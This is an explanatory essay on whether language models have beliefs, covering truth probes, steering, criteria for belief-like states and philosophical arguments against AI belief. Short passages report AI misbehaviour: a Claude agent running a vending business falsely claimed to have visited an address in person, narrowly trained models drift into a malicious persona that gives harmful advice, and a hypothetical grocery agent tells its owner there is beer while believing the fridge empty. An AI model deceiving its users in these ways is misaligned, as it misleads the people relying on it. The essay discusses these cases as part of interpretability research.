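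Some of the evidence is less favourable. Language models that have learned that A is B may fail to recognise that B is A. Othello-GPT may use thousands of narrow rules to get from the board to its next move, which looks less like reasoning than using a few general rules would. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that systems can meet their conditions to different degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly.

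They leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that belief requires. They worry mainly that a small change in the wording of a request can change what a model does. If an activation that represents P guides the model's answer to one version of a question but not to another, it is hard to say that the model believes P. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things in pursuit of it. The first reply doesn't account for a model that contradicts itself within a single conversation. The second could explain away any inconsistency, so it needs independent evidence of such a goal, perhaps from the model's internals.

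Goldstein and Levinstein's 2026 published version reaches the same conclusions as their 2024 preprint. It adds newer evidence about representation, including the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a discussion of agents that write software. Such an agent breaks a task into parts, edits several files, runs tests and tries something else when the tests fail. Goldstein and Levinstein hold back from describing this in terms of beliefs about the code, natural as that description is, because users set the agent's goals, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and current training produces shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt.

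Only the point about shallow tendencies seems to count much against AI systems having beliefs. An employee whose boss sets all her goals still has beliefs about where the office is, and a patient with severe amnesia can still believe that it is raining. Software can also save an agent's notes between sessions.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives two reasons for looking inside a model to find its beliefs. First, the usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly on models. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and might not be motivated by it if it could. Second, researchers have far better access to a model than to a brain. They can inspect every activation, change any of them and restart the model from exactly the same state.

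The first reason has weakened since 2024, when Herrmann and Levinstein wrote that models did no long-term planning. That is hard to say of today's coding agents, and Smolin and Wilder have since got fairly consistent answers from strong models by offering them imaginary bets. The second reason still holds for anyone with access to a model's weights.

Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and that the model uses when generating text. They propose four criteria for such a tag. For each criterion, the table gives a hypothetical example of a tag that fails it.

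| Criterion | What it requires | A state that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state mostly marks true claims as true, at least on subjects where one would expect the model to be right | It marks "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" as true equally often |
| Coherence | The model's markings fit together logically | It marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true |
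| Uniformity | The same kind of state does the job on different subjects | It separates true from false claims about cities but does no better than chance on arithmetic |
| Use | The state helps to produce the model's output | Researchers can read from it that Paris is in France, but changing it makes no difference to anything the model writes |

The accuracy requirement applies to a kind of state as a whole, so it allows for some false beliefs. An astrologer may be wrong in everything she believes about the planets' influence and still have mostly true beliefs about her house, her friends and her breakfast. If a supposed truth tag were right no more often than chance, there would be little reason to think it had anything to do with truth.

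Uniformity is easier to dispute. A brain might store beliefs about faces quite differently from beliefs about arithmetic, and both would still be beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein defend their criteria partly by arguing that researchers need a state that works as a belief inside the model and that people can also find and measure. A state that works as a belief but is too tangled for anyone to read would not meet this standard, so a model that fails the criteria could still have beliefs that researchers can't yet recognise.

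### How researchers train and test a truth probe

Researchers usually look for a truth tag with a probe like the one for Othello-GPT. The procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. They collect statements and label each as true or false. Friedman and Duede give the examples "China is bigger than the Vatican" (true) and "Russia is smaller than Hungary" (false).
2. They run each statement through the model and save the activations at one layer, often those for the last token. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token is the one whose activations can reflect the whole sentence.
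3. They train a classifier to predict the labels from the activations. The classifier never receives the words themselves.
4. They test it on statements that it didn't meet in training, preferably on new subjects and in new grammatical forms.

The simplest kind of classifier is a linear probe. Suppose that each sentence produced only two activations, h₁ and h₂, where a real model has thousands. The probe computes a score s and turns it into a probability:

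s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Training adjusts w₁, w₂ and b so that true statements get probabilities near 1 and false ones get probabilities near 0. Suppose the result is w₁ = 1.5, w₂ = −0.5 and b = −1. A sentence with activations (2, 1) scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. A sentence with activations (0, 1) scores −1.5, which gives 0.18. Researchers call (w₁, w₂) a truth direction, because activations that lie further along it get a higher score.

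Researchers can also test whether the model uses the truth direction by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations and letting the model continue from there. In the example, steering the second sentence changes its activations from (0, 1) to (1.5, 0.5) and raises the probe's estimate from 0.18 to 0.73. If the model then continues as though the sentence were true, the direction affects its behaviour. If its output does not change, the probe may have found information that the model does not use.

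A powerful probe might also work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's activations, as in the worry about Othello-GPT. One safeguard is to train an identical probe on random labels. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a test of this kind with DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning. The probe had to predict the model's final answers to multiple-choice questions. An attention probe, which can weigh up the activations from many tokens, got 87.98% right. The same kind of probe trained on random labels got 28.24%, no better than chance, so the successful probe was reading information that was already in the activations. A linear probe got only 31.85%, so researchers who had tried no other kind might have wrongly concluded that the information was missing.

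Linear probes do much better on short factual statements. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that used activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B to distinguish clear truths from clear falsehoods with 94% accuracy. In later layers, the information was either lost or no longer in a form that a linear probe could separate. So when a model gives a wrong answer, its earlier layers may still have contained information that the answer was wrong.

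That figure doesn't carry over to everything a model writes. In *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026), linear probes applied to models' step-by-step reasoning reached only about 55% accuracy on single tokens and a little over 69% on whole sentences. The results improved when researchers grouped similar sentences and trained a separate probe for each group, which is some evidence against uniformity.

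### From failed negations to all four criteria

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on affirmative statements and found that it distinguished true ones from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that the success of such probes didn't carry over to negated statements. A probe trained on "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" might learn only that Paris goes with France. It would then label "Paris is not in France" as true and "Paris is not in Japan" as false.

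Levinstein and Herrmann also examined a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It takes pairs of contradictory statements and searches for a direction on which the probabilities of the two statements in each pair add up to 1. Truth behaves like this, but so do other properties. If most people would agree with one statement in a pair, most would disagree with the other, so the method could easily find popularity instead. Levinstein and Herrmann thought such methods were unlikely to succeed even if models do have beliefs.

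Later researchers got further. Friedman and Duede cite work by Marks and Tegmark, who found a clear linear structure for truth in sufficiently large models. It carried over from one dataset to another, and the researchers could use it to change whether a model treated a statement as true. Bürger and colleagues then found two directions where others had looked for one. Their account can be written as:

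a ≈ μ + τt₁ + τpt₂

Here a stands for a statement's activations and μ for the average on its topic. τ is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The general truth direction, t₁, works the same way for both kinds of statement, while t₂ reverses for negations. If every training statement is affirmative, p is always 1, so the probe can't separate t₁ from t₂ and learns a mixture of the two. The t₂ part of that mixture points the wrong way for negated statements. This explains the earlier failure and suggests training on both kinds of statement.

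Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models on all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They trained linear probes, with controls, on activations from the residual stream and from single attention heads. The residual stream is the list of numbers for each token that every layer updates by addition, and attention heads are the units within a layer that each compute attention separately.

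Large models did well on accuracy, since their activations, as measured by the probes, were strongly sensitive to truth. They also did well on use, because steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behavior. On uniformity, Mendozza and Søgaard found that probes trained on varied data gave truth directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate across the models. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads.

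To measure coherence, they used calibrated probes, whose outputs can be read as probabilities, and tested probes across different datasets. If a coherent believer gives "The pills are in the drawer" a probability of 0.9, she should give "The pills are not in the drawer" 0.1. Moderate coherence means a model's internal markings fit together only partly. This doesn't rule out belief-like states, because Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria come in degrees, and people's beliefs don't fit together perfectly either. The imperfect fit would still matter to a nurse who relied on the markings to find out where a robot judged the pills to be.

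Mendozza and Søgaard say that their results fit some philosophical accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, and support the view that models can have propositional attitudes on those accounts. The claim is reasonable as long as it is limited to those accounts. Davidson would still ask whether the model grasps that it can be mistaken, which a probe for true and false statements doesn't test.

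### What a probe result can show about belief

A probe that does well on new statements shows that a model's activations contain information that correlates with the labels. It is harder to show that the information is about truth. Friedman and Duede point out that "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts" might fit nearly all the same statements as "true". Test statements can sometimes separate these properties, but the results can be ambiguous. Suppose a probe marks the myth about using 10% of the brain as true. The probe might be detecting popularity, or it might be correctly detecting what the model represents as true, in which case the model is mistaken about the myth. To find out, one would have to check whether the model relies on the myth elsewhere, for instance when a user asks what would happen if a surgeon removed the supposedly unused 90%.

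Recent work adds other candidates. According to *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), a standard way of finding such a direction picks up "answer-ness", or roughly whether the text is an answer at all. A direction found by contrasting correct answers with incorrect ones is much better at telling them apart. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) denies, in its subtitle, that probing and steering reach concepts at all. It relates probe scores to the answers that go with a model's activations. If that is right, a probe might reveal which answer a model is about to give, which differs from what the model believes when it says something false on purpose.

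Steering gives stronger evidence than a probe alone because it shows that changing a state changes what the model does. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that models tended to stand by answers that their internal states marked as correct and to retract those marked as incorrect, even when the markings were wrong. Steering a model towards "incorrect" made it much more likely to retract its answer. Instead of stopping after the answer, it would first try to produce more information to check the answer against, such as a person's birthplace. Steering towards "correct" made retraction less likely.

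This is close to what a representationalist requires of a belief. The state carries information about an answer, sensibly affects what the model does next, and can be mistaken. However, it concerns only whether the model's own answer is right. Steering can also push activations outside their usual range, so it may show what a state can do more clearly than what it normally does.

A probe's failure to find information is weak evidence against belief, because the information might be there in a form the probe can't detect. Probes of activations also reveal little about standing beliefs. They may show how a model responds to "Paris is the capital of France" when the sentence is in its context, but the weights could store that fact for months without it appearing in the activations.

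### Propositional interpretability and its critics

Chalmers has proposed a much larger project, which he calls propositional interpretability. It would interpret a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires. Ideally, researchers would build what he calls a thought logger, which would record a system's relevant attitudes as they changed. For the grocery agent described earlier, the log might show that it believed the fridge was empty when it told its owner there was beer.

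Researchers already have some of the tools. Goldstein and Levinstein mention sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features without labels from researchers. Researchers used these to find thousands of features in Claude 3 Sonnet that people could interpret, including ones for particular people and places, errors in code and deceptive behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention activation oracles, which are language models trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary words.

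A list of active features isn't enough to identify a model's beliefs. If a model reads "Alice lives in Laos and Bob lives in Peru", the features for both people and both countries may be active, but the list doesn't show who lives where. It also doesn't show whether the model believes the sentence, doubts it or is treating it as part of a story.

Friedman and Duede doubt that better tools of this kind would be enough. One of their examples is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it for some purpose, as a lawyer might accept her client's innocence while building her case. Both can affect what a system does, occur across many subjects and be fairly coherent, so an accepted claim might meet all the criteria that Herrmann and Levinstein set for belief. Telling them apart requires varying the situation. Belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same when only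 the stakes change, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake.

Friedman and Duede also worry that researchers find the concepts they go looking for. Probes for Othello-GPT gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled the squares as black and white or as belonging to the current player and the opponent. A similar choice of labels might decide what a truth probe appears to find. Friedman and Duede would therefore have researchers start by studying what a model does across many realistic settings, then use its internals to help explain the results. Neuroscientists similarly need to know what an animal does before they can understand its brain.

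*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) supports the case for more varied tests. It reports that models could stop giving facts they had previously given with perfect consistency when researchers added mildly distracting material to the context. This happened less when the model also gave coherent answers to related questions. Asking the same question a hundred times would have missed this difference, and a probe trained on isolated sentences might have missed it too.

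Their criticism works better against probes used alone than against the criteria, because Herrmann and Levinstein already require a state to affect what the model writes, and Chalmers includes behaviour in his definition of the project. Internal evidence can also help draw the distinction that Friedman and Duede raise. Suppose a medical assistant says a patient has no allergies when drafting a leaflet, but asks for confirmation before writing a prescription. From its behaviour alone, it is hard to tell whether the higher stakes have made it doubt the claim or whether it still believes the claim and is being careful. If a well-tested probe gave the same high reading in both cases, that would be evidence that it was being careful. Friedman and Duede say working out the right dataset for such a test would be a research project in itself.

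## Arguments that no AI system really believes

Probes and behavioural tests can reveal an AI system's beliefs only if the system can have beliefs. Many critics think it can't. They argue that language models only predict text, have no contact with the things they write about, or lack consciousness. Others point out that developers train the models to produce likely text, which need not be true, or that one model plays so many characters that nobody could say who held the beliefs.

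### "It only predicts text"

1. Next-token prediction fully explains everything that a language model writes.
2. If something other than belief fully explains what a system does, there is no reason to think that the system has beliefs.
3. Therefore, there is no reason to think that a language model has beliefs.

Murray Shanahan used similar reasoning when he warned about applying words such as "knows" and "believes" to language models. Suppose someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and a model adds "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan argued that the user has in effect asked which words are likely to come next in human writing, and that "Neil Armstrong" is the answer to that question rather than to one about the Moon. His warning was mainly about the bare model. He thought it made more sense to speak of belief in a system that could check its claims against the world and revise them.

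*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) distinguishes three positions on saying that a chatbot believes something. On the "mindless machines" view, saying so is false and inappropriate. On the "mere roleplay" view, it is false but useful, much as it is useful to discuss what Hamlet believes. On the "minimal cognitive agents" view, which Shevlin develops, chatbots may have beliefs and desires to a limited degree.

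He replies that describing a system at one level doesn't rule out describing it at another. He borrows three levels from the cognitive scientist David Marr: the task a system performs, the steps it takes to perform the task, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. For example, the task of a person's sense of temperature is to detect when it is too hot or too cold. It does this by comparing signals from warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive cells, and its physical parts are nerves in the skin, spinal cord and brain. All of this can be true while Sydney believes that the room is cold. Similarly, "it predicts the next token" describes a language model's task and "it multiplies matrices" describes its steps, but neither description settles whether the model also has beliefs.

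*Deflating Deflationism*, which Shevlin co-wrote, proposes two tests for arguments of this kind. The text-prediction explanation must compete with the explanation in terms of belief, and it must be the better explanation. Often the two don't compete, since a model could get better at predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" by learning arithmetic. It is also hard to see why the text-prediction explanation would be better, because it fits whatever the model writes. A model is predicting text whether it names Paris or Lyon as the capital of France. But if it believes the capital is Paris, one can expect it to use that fact when it plans a trip or answers a question about the Louvre.

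Critics can make a stronger case by offering a more specific explanation, for example that a model matches questions to familiar answers. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son needs an operation, but the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some language models kept giving this answer when users changed the riddle so that the mother had died. The matching explanation predicts such mistakes, so it is a real alternative explanation. But people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although the Ark was Noah's. One such mistake doesn't show that a person or a model never thinks about what a question says. To show that, critics would need to find the same failure across many kinds of question.

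The argument works much better against what models say about themselves. Human writing is full of sentences such as "I feel sad" and "I'm certain of it", so a model trained on it would produce them whether or not they were true. Shevlin mentions a version of Claude that its developer, Anthropic, put in charge of a small vending business. It claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver goods. A model's statement that it believes something is therefore weak evidence that it does. Its answers about Paris are better evidence of belief, because people can check whether it uses them consistently.

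### "Its words have no connection to the world"

1. To believe something about beer, a system needs internal states that are about beer, and not only about the word "beer".
2. A language model has dealt only with words, and relations among words cannot make a state be about anything else.
3. Therefore, a language model has no beliefs about beer or anything else outside text.

The most famous of these arguments is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese characters, and he uses the rulebook to choose which characters to send back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. He can perfectly answer a question about whether there is beer in the fridge without knowing that it was about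 beer. Searle argued that a computer likewise only handles symbols according to their shapes, so running a program can never be enough for understanding.

Many critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. But this assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, no system he runs in his head can understand it either. People who accept the critics' reply already reject that assumption, so Searle's answer gives them no new reason to change their minds.

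A second version of the worry is that AI systems lack contact with the world. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a computer with someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Emily Bender and colleagues later made a related point, reported in *Deflating Deflationism*, that a language model writes without meaning to communicate and without any picture of the world or its reader, because it never learned by sharing thoughts with anyone. The paper replies that this claim needs evidence, because a writer's intentions affect what she writes next, and a model might learn to represent them in order to predict her words.

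In 2023, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière gave the most direct reply to the second premise, based on how developers train the models. Like Goldstein and Levinstein, they treat training as a stand-in for evolution. In their view, training on people's ratings can give internal states the function of tracking things in the world. If raters prefer answers that put the Eiffel Tower where it is, training will tend to keep internal states that track the tower's location. Those states then succeeded because of a fact about the tower, and not only because of which words follow which. A rater who wrongly thinks the tower is in Lyon will reward a false answer, but arguably that answer will still be about the tower.

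Another reply is that models inherit the reference of their words from people. Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that speakers can refer to someone they know almost nothing about. Someone who has picked up the name "Feynman", and can say only that he was some physicist, still refers to Feynman, because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to the man himself. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have applied this idea to language models, whose use of "Feynman" goes back through their training data to people who knew him. In this respect a model differs from an ant that Hilary Putnam imagined, which has no connection with Winston Churchill but happens to leave a line in the sand that looks like him.

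Kripke added that a speaker inherits a name's reference only if she intends to use the name as others did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. This condition weakens the reply, because whether a model intends anything is part of the dispute. Inherited reference also doesn't require belief, since a printed encyclopedia can refer to Feynman without believing anything about him. It can therefore explain how a model's sentences are about the world, but it doesn't show that the model has a belief. Mollo and Millière's reply is more useful here because it concerns the model's internal states.

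Developers now connect many models to images, web searches and other tools, so the claim that these models have dealt only with words is often false. Searle thought such connections wouldn't help. If the people outside the room connected a camera to it, he said, the man would receive more symbols without knowing that they came from a camera. Mollo and Millière agree that a camera alone isn't enough, since a picture can pass through a system without any of the system's states having the function of tracking what the picture shows. But they think a system without a camera can have such states.

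### "Believing requires consciousness"

1. Only something capable of conscious experience can have beliefs.
2. No AI system is capable of conscious experience.
3. Therefore, no AI system has beliefs.

Searle also defended a version of the first premise. People believe things under particular descriptions. For example, Sydney may believe there is beer in the fridge without believing there is a dilute ethanol solution in it, although beer is roughly that. Searle thought that only the way things seem to Sydney, not any fact about her neurons or behaviour, could settle which description she believes it under. On his view, an unconscious state counts as a belief only because it could become conscious. Shevlin notes that the philosopher Uriah Kriegel also bases at least some mental content directly on conscious experience.

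Opponents point out that psychologists often explain people's behaviour by unconscious attitudes and motives, and that researchers explain insects' behaviour without assuming that insects are conscious. Sydney also still believes that there is beer in the fridge while she is in a dreamless sleep. These examples show that a belief needn't be conscious at the time, but Searle already accepted that, since the sleeping Sydney could wake up and think about the beer. A better objection is that her other dispositions can settle whether she thinks of the drink as beer or as dilute ethanol. If she wants a beer and hears that the fridge contains dilute ethanol, she may not get up. A functionalist would say that this difference in what she infers and does is enough, whatever it is like to be her.

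Shevlin's work suggests a reason to treat belief differently from some other mental states. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, yet they can do tasks that most people do with imagery, such as working out how an object would look if it were rotated. We say that they do these tasks without imagery, not that they have a different kind of imagery, so whether someone has imagery depends on how she does the task. Shevlin calls states like this "deep" and thinks that pain and nausea are probably among them. Belief seems to be "shallow". If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against animal farming, we say that she believes eating meat is wrong, without knowing anything about the processes in her head. It is therefore easier to imagine a machine with beliefs than one with nausea.

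The second premise can also be challenged, partly because researchers have begun looking for consciousness-related mechanisms inside language models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested for a global workspace, a mechanism that neuroscientists have proposed in people. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain run separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" that makes it available to all of them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the difference with someone reading. Circuits in her brain adjust her posture without her noticing, but she can describe and reason about where she plans to shop.

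The researchers looked for information that a model could put into words if the occasion arose. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words the model produces later:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

Here hₗ stands for the activations at layer l, h_final for those at the last layer, and the fraction for how much h_final changes when hₗ changes slightly. The researchers averaged this fraction over positions in the text and over a thousand prompts, so that the result would reflect what an activation leads the model to say in general rather than in one context. Multiplying an activation by Jₗ and passing the result through the model's final step gives a ranked list of words. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the model's activity that this method picks out.

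The J-space did much of what a workspace should do. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7, although neither appeared in the sentence. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" in the J-space with "French". The model then said that the passage was in French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and named the franc as the country's old currency. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the J-space altogether, the model still wrote fluently but had difficulty with complex reasoning.

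The researchers distinguish this kind of availability, which philosophers call access consciousness, from subjective experience, or phenomenal consciousness. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. They also don't claim to have found everything that the theory describes in the brain. The model has no clearly separate specialised processors, and information passes through its layers in one direction, whereas in the brain it circulates in loops. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens. Anthropic was studying its own model, but it invited outside researchers to comment, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the findings on a model with publicly available weights.

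The commentators disagreed about what the result means for consciousness. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, think that consciousness consists in information entering such a workspace, so they take the result as evidence of some degree of consciousness (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They still see large differences from human beings, since Claude has no body and doesn't form lasting memories of its conversations. They also wanted better evidence that information enters the J-space all at once, as it seems to enter human consciousness. Researchers at Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, called the findings the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models from research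 on their internal mechanisms, but they remain "very uncertain" whether the models have experiences.

The result matters most to someone who thinks that a believer must be able to use its beliefs in speech and reasoning. The experiment with Spanish shows a model doing this, since changing one internal state changed its answers to several different questions. Someone who thinks that a believer must have experiences can accept this and still hold that the model believes nothing. But to support the premise that Claude has no experiences by pointing out that it is a machine, she also needs a reason to think that machines can't be conscious.

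### "It aims at likely text, not truth"

1. A state is a belief only if it is supposed to be true, so that being false is enough to make it defective.
2. The internal states of a language model are supposed only to help it predict likely text.
3. Therefore, none of these states is a belief.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) explains the first premise by comparing belief with imagination. An office worker can imagine that she is the head chef at a French restaurant without making a mistake, but if she believes it, she has made one, even if the belief makes her more confident in her own kitchen. Philosophers often express this by saying that belief aims at truth.

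The second premise is that developers reward a base model for matching the text in its training data. The model might form an accurate picture of the world because this helps it predict what people write, but a simpler, false picture that led to equally good predictions would meet the developers' standard just as well. This argument differs from the worry about grounding because Hofweber and colleagues grant that a model's states represent the world. They argue that a base model could still lack beliefs, because representing the world isn't enough for believing.

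Hofweber and colleagues don't think the argument covers every language model. After the first stage of training, developers often reward answers for being truthful as well as for being helpful or concise. Training then favours internal states partly because they help the model say true things, and truth can become part of what those states are for. They think developers could achieve the same thing by connecting a model to a camera, so that its states respond to what is in front of it, or by deliberately choosing accurate training text. If the text just happened to be true, the model would still only be supposed to match it.

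Whether a model's states aim at truth also affects which standards apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational, which means falling short of a standard that applies to you, from being arational, which means that no such standard applies. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't is irrational, while a toaster is arational. A base model trained on the internet learns from people who contradict each other, so if it reproduces their contradictions, it is doing what its developers trained it to do. People, by contrast, are trying to describe a single world that contains no contradictions, and a model trained to be truthful is in a similar position. If some of its states are beliefs, they should not contradict each other.

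To apply the same idea to degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in P by asking, "Is it the case that P?" and looking at the probabilities of its possible replies:

credence in P = a / (a + d)

A model's credence in a claim can be defined as the probability it gives to agreeing, in any wording such as "yes" or "indeed", divided by the total probability it gives to agreeing or disagreeing. If a model gives a 60% probability to agreeing that Paris is in France, 20% to disagreeing and 20% to avoiding the question, its credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. To be coherent, it should then have a credence of 0.25 that Paris is not in France. If the same method gives 0.5 instead, the incoherence is a fault in a model trained for truthfulness, but a base model may have learned that people phrase the two questions in different situations. The definition covers only what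 a model reveals in its answers, so it would give the wrong result for a model that lies.

One could object that raters reward whatever they believe to be true, so the model's states track human opinion rather than truth. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this worry but compare it with an old problem about perception, which might also connect people only with how things appear. The objection is weaker when developers train a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as whether a piece of code runs, because the reward then doesn't depend on a rater's opinion.

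If a state can't be a belief when truth is only useful for some further goal, the argument may also rule out human beliefs. Natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners survive and have children, and true beliefs were often a means to that. A defender could answer that people, unlike base models, correct themselves and each other for saying false things. That difference is real, but it makes belief depend on how a system responds to error, and some AI systems might respond in the right way. Someone who doesn't think belief has a built-in aim can also reject the first premise.

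### "There is no single believer"

1. Every belief belongs to a believer.
2. A language model plays many characters that contradict each other, and behind them there is no single believer to whom the beliefs could belong.
3. Therefore, a language model has no beliefs.

Shanahan and colleagues suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. People can then use words such as "believes" to predict what it will write without assuming that it has a mind. This works well for a chatbot that claims to have a body. Shanahan's group mainly offered the suggestion as a useful way to talk, but Shevlin turns it into the stronger view that a chatbot has nothing beyond the roles it plays.

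Shevlin objects to this stronger view because roles normally need someone to play them. An actor can make a character sound angry because the actor knows how angry people behave and intends to imitate them. One possible reply is that a model resembles the Surrealists' game of exquisite corpse, in which each player adds to a picture after seeing only a small part of it. The picture may make sense although nobody planned it. Shevlin thinks this comparison fits older models, which drifted from one voice to another, better than it fits current assistants. Current assistants keep to a fairly stable character while searching the web, taking in new information and working with other agents, and something has to keep track of that information whatever character the model is playing.

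That still leaves the question of what the believer would be. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several candidates. One is the network, meaning the model with its weights, which may take part in thousands of conversations at once. Another is the model as it runs in one conversation. A third is a persona, a stable character with its own values and beliefs, which one could count either as a separate believer in each conversation or as a single believer wherever it appears. The paper rejects the computer hardware because one conversation may move between servers in different states, and one server handles many conversations.

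Chalmers rejects the network as a candidate because its behaviour varies so much between contexts. The conversation is a better candidate, but the philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that little connects one step of a conversation with the next apart from the written transcript. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention also carries forward a great deal of stored information that isn't in the text. In one fairly small model, Llama 3 70B, the calculation at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, looking back at 100 tokens). In another study, Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, and Claude ended the line with that word. If someone switched to a different model halfway through, the new model would receive the words so far but not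 the stored plan, and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that switching models probably brings a new mind into the conversation, while Chalmers prefers to count the whole thread as one.

Personas are a serious alternative because a model's character can change during a conversation. Researchers have found directions in a model's activations, called persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. When developers train a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, it can shift along the malicious direction and start giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Carefully chosen conversations can have the same effect without further training. Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment with Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation that had led it to present itself as a conscious being. They asked it ten times who it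 was, and it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. After they edited the stored activations from its earlier replies, without changing the words, it called itself a "language model" all ten times. The persona therefore seems to depend partly on information that isn't in the transcript, though this was a preliminary test on one model.

Suppose a model in its usual assistant persona says that an investment is risky, and the same model in a malicious persona says it isn't. The table shows what follows if both statements are sincere.

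| Candidate believer | The personas appear in separate conversations | The persona changes during one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The network | One believer contradicts itself | One believer contradicts itself |
| The conversation | Two believers disagree | One believer changes its mind |
| The persona within one conversation | Two believers disagree | One believer replaces another |
| The persona across all conversations | Two believers disagree | Two believers take turns |

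Treating the network as the believer is the least helpful option, since saying that it believes both things doesn't help anyone predict what it will say next. Treating each conversation as a believer works well when the two statements come from separate chats. A change within one chat can be compared to the case of Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod passed through his head. People usually say that he was the same man with a different personality, and he kept his memories, much as the malicious persona still has access to what the assistant worked out earlier. Counting the personas as separate believers makes each one more consistent, but it means that the second starts with access to the first one's thoughts.

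Treating a persona as one believer across all conversations creates another problem. If one user gives the assistant good evidence that a company has gone bankrupt, and another gives it good evidence that the company hasn't, the assistant will believe both at once. Beckmann and Butlin compare this with a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. But a person can usually compare her old belief with her new one, whereas the assistant in one conversation normally can't consult the assistant in the other. It therefore seems best, by default, to describe an AI system's beliefs one conversation at a time, noting the persona whenever it changes.

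The malicious persona might also be lying, in which case both personas have the same belief about the investment but only one states it. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that could help distinguish lying from a real difference in belief. When models played convincing historical characters, their internal markings of true and false stayed largely the same, but malicious training changed them more broadly. So a model that briefly plays a flat-earther probably hasn't become a separate believer with different views about the Earth.

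None of this settles the question. Beckmann and Butlin's persona views depend on personas having fairly clear boundaries, and much of the evidence comes from one study of 275 roles in three models. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) adds that researchers construct a persona vector, which is a direction, from a contrast they have chosen, so finding one doesn't by itself show that there is a separate character. But the argument against AI belief requires that there be no believer at all. Several of the candidates, which are the network, the conversation and the persona, could be believers, and people can disagree about how to count believers while agreeing that there is at least one.

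### Which AI systems the arguments would exclude

Only two of these arguments could show that no present AI system believes anything, and neither does so on its own. If Searle was right about the Chinese room, no computer can understand anything just by running a program, whether it has a camera, a robot body or a single lifelong character. But Searle regarded the brain as a biological machine, and he allowed that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could have a mind. The argument from consciousness rules out belief in every AI system only if none can be conscious, and a machine of that kind might be.

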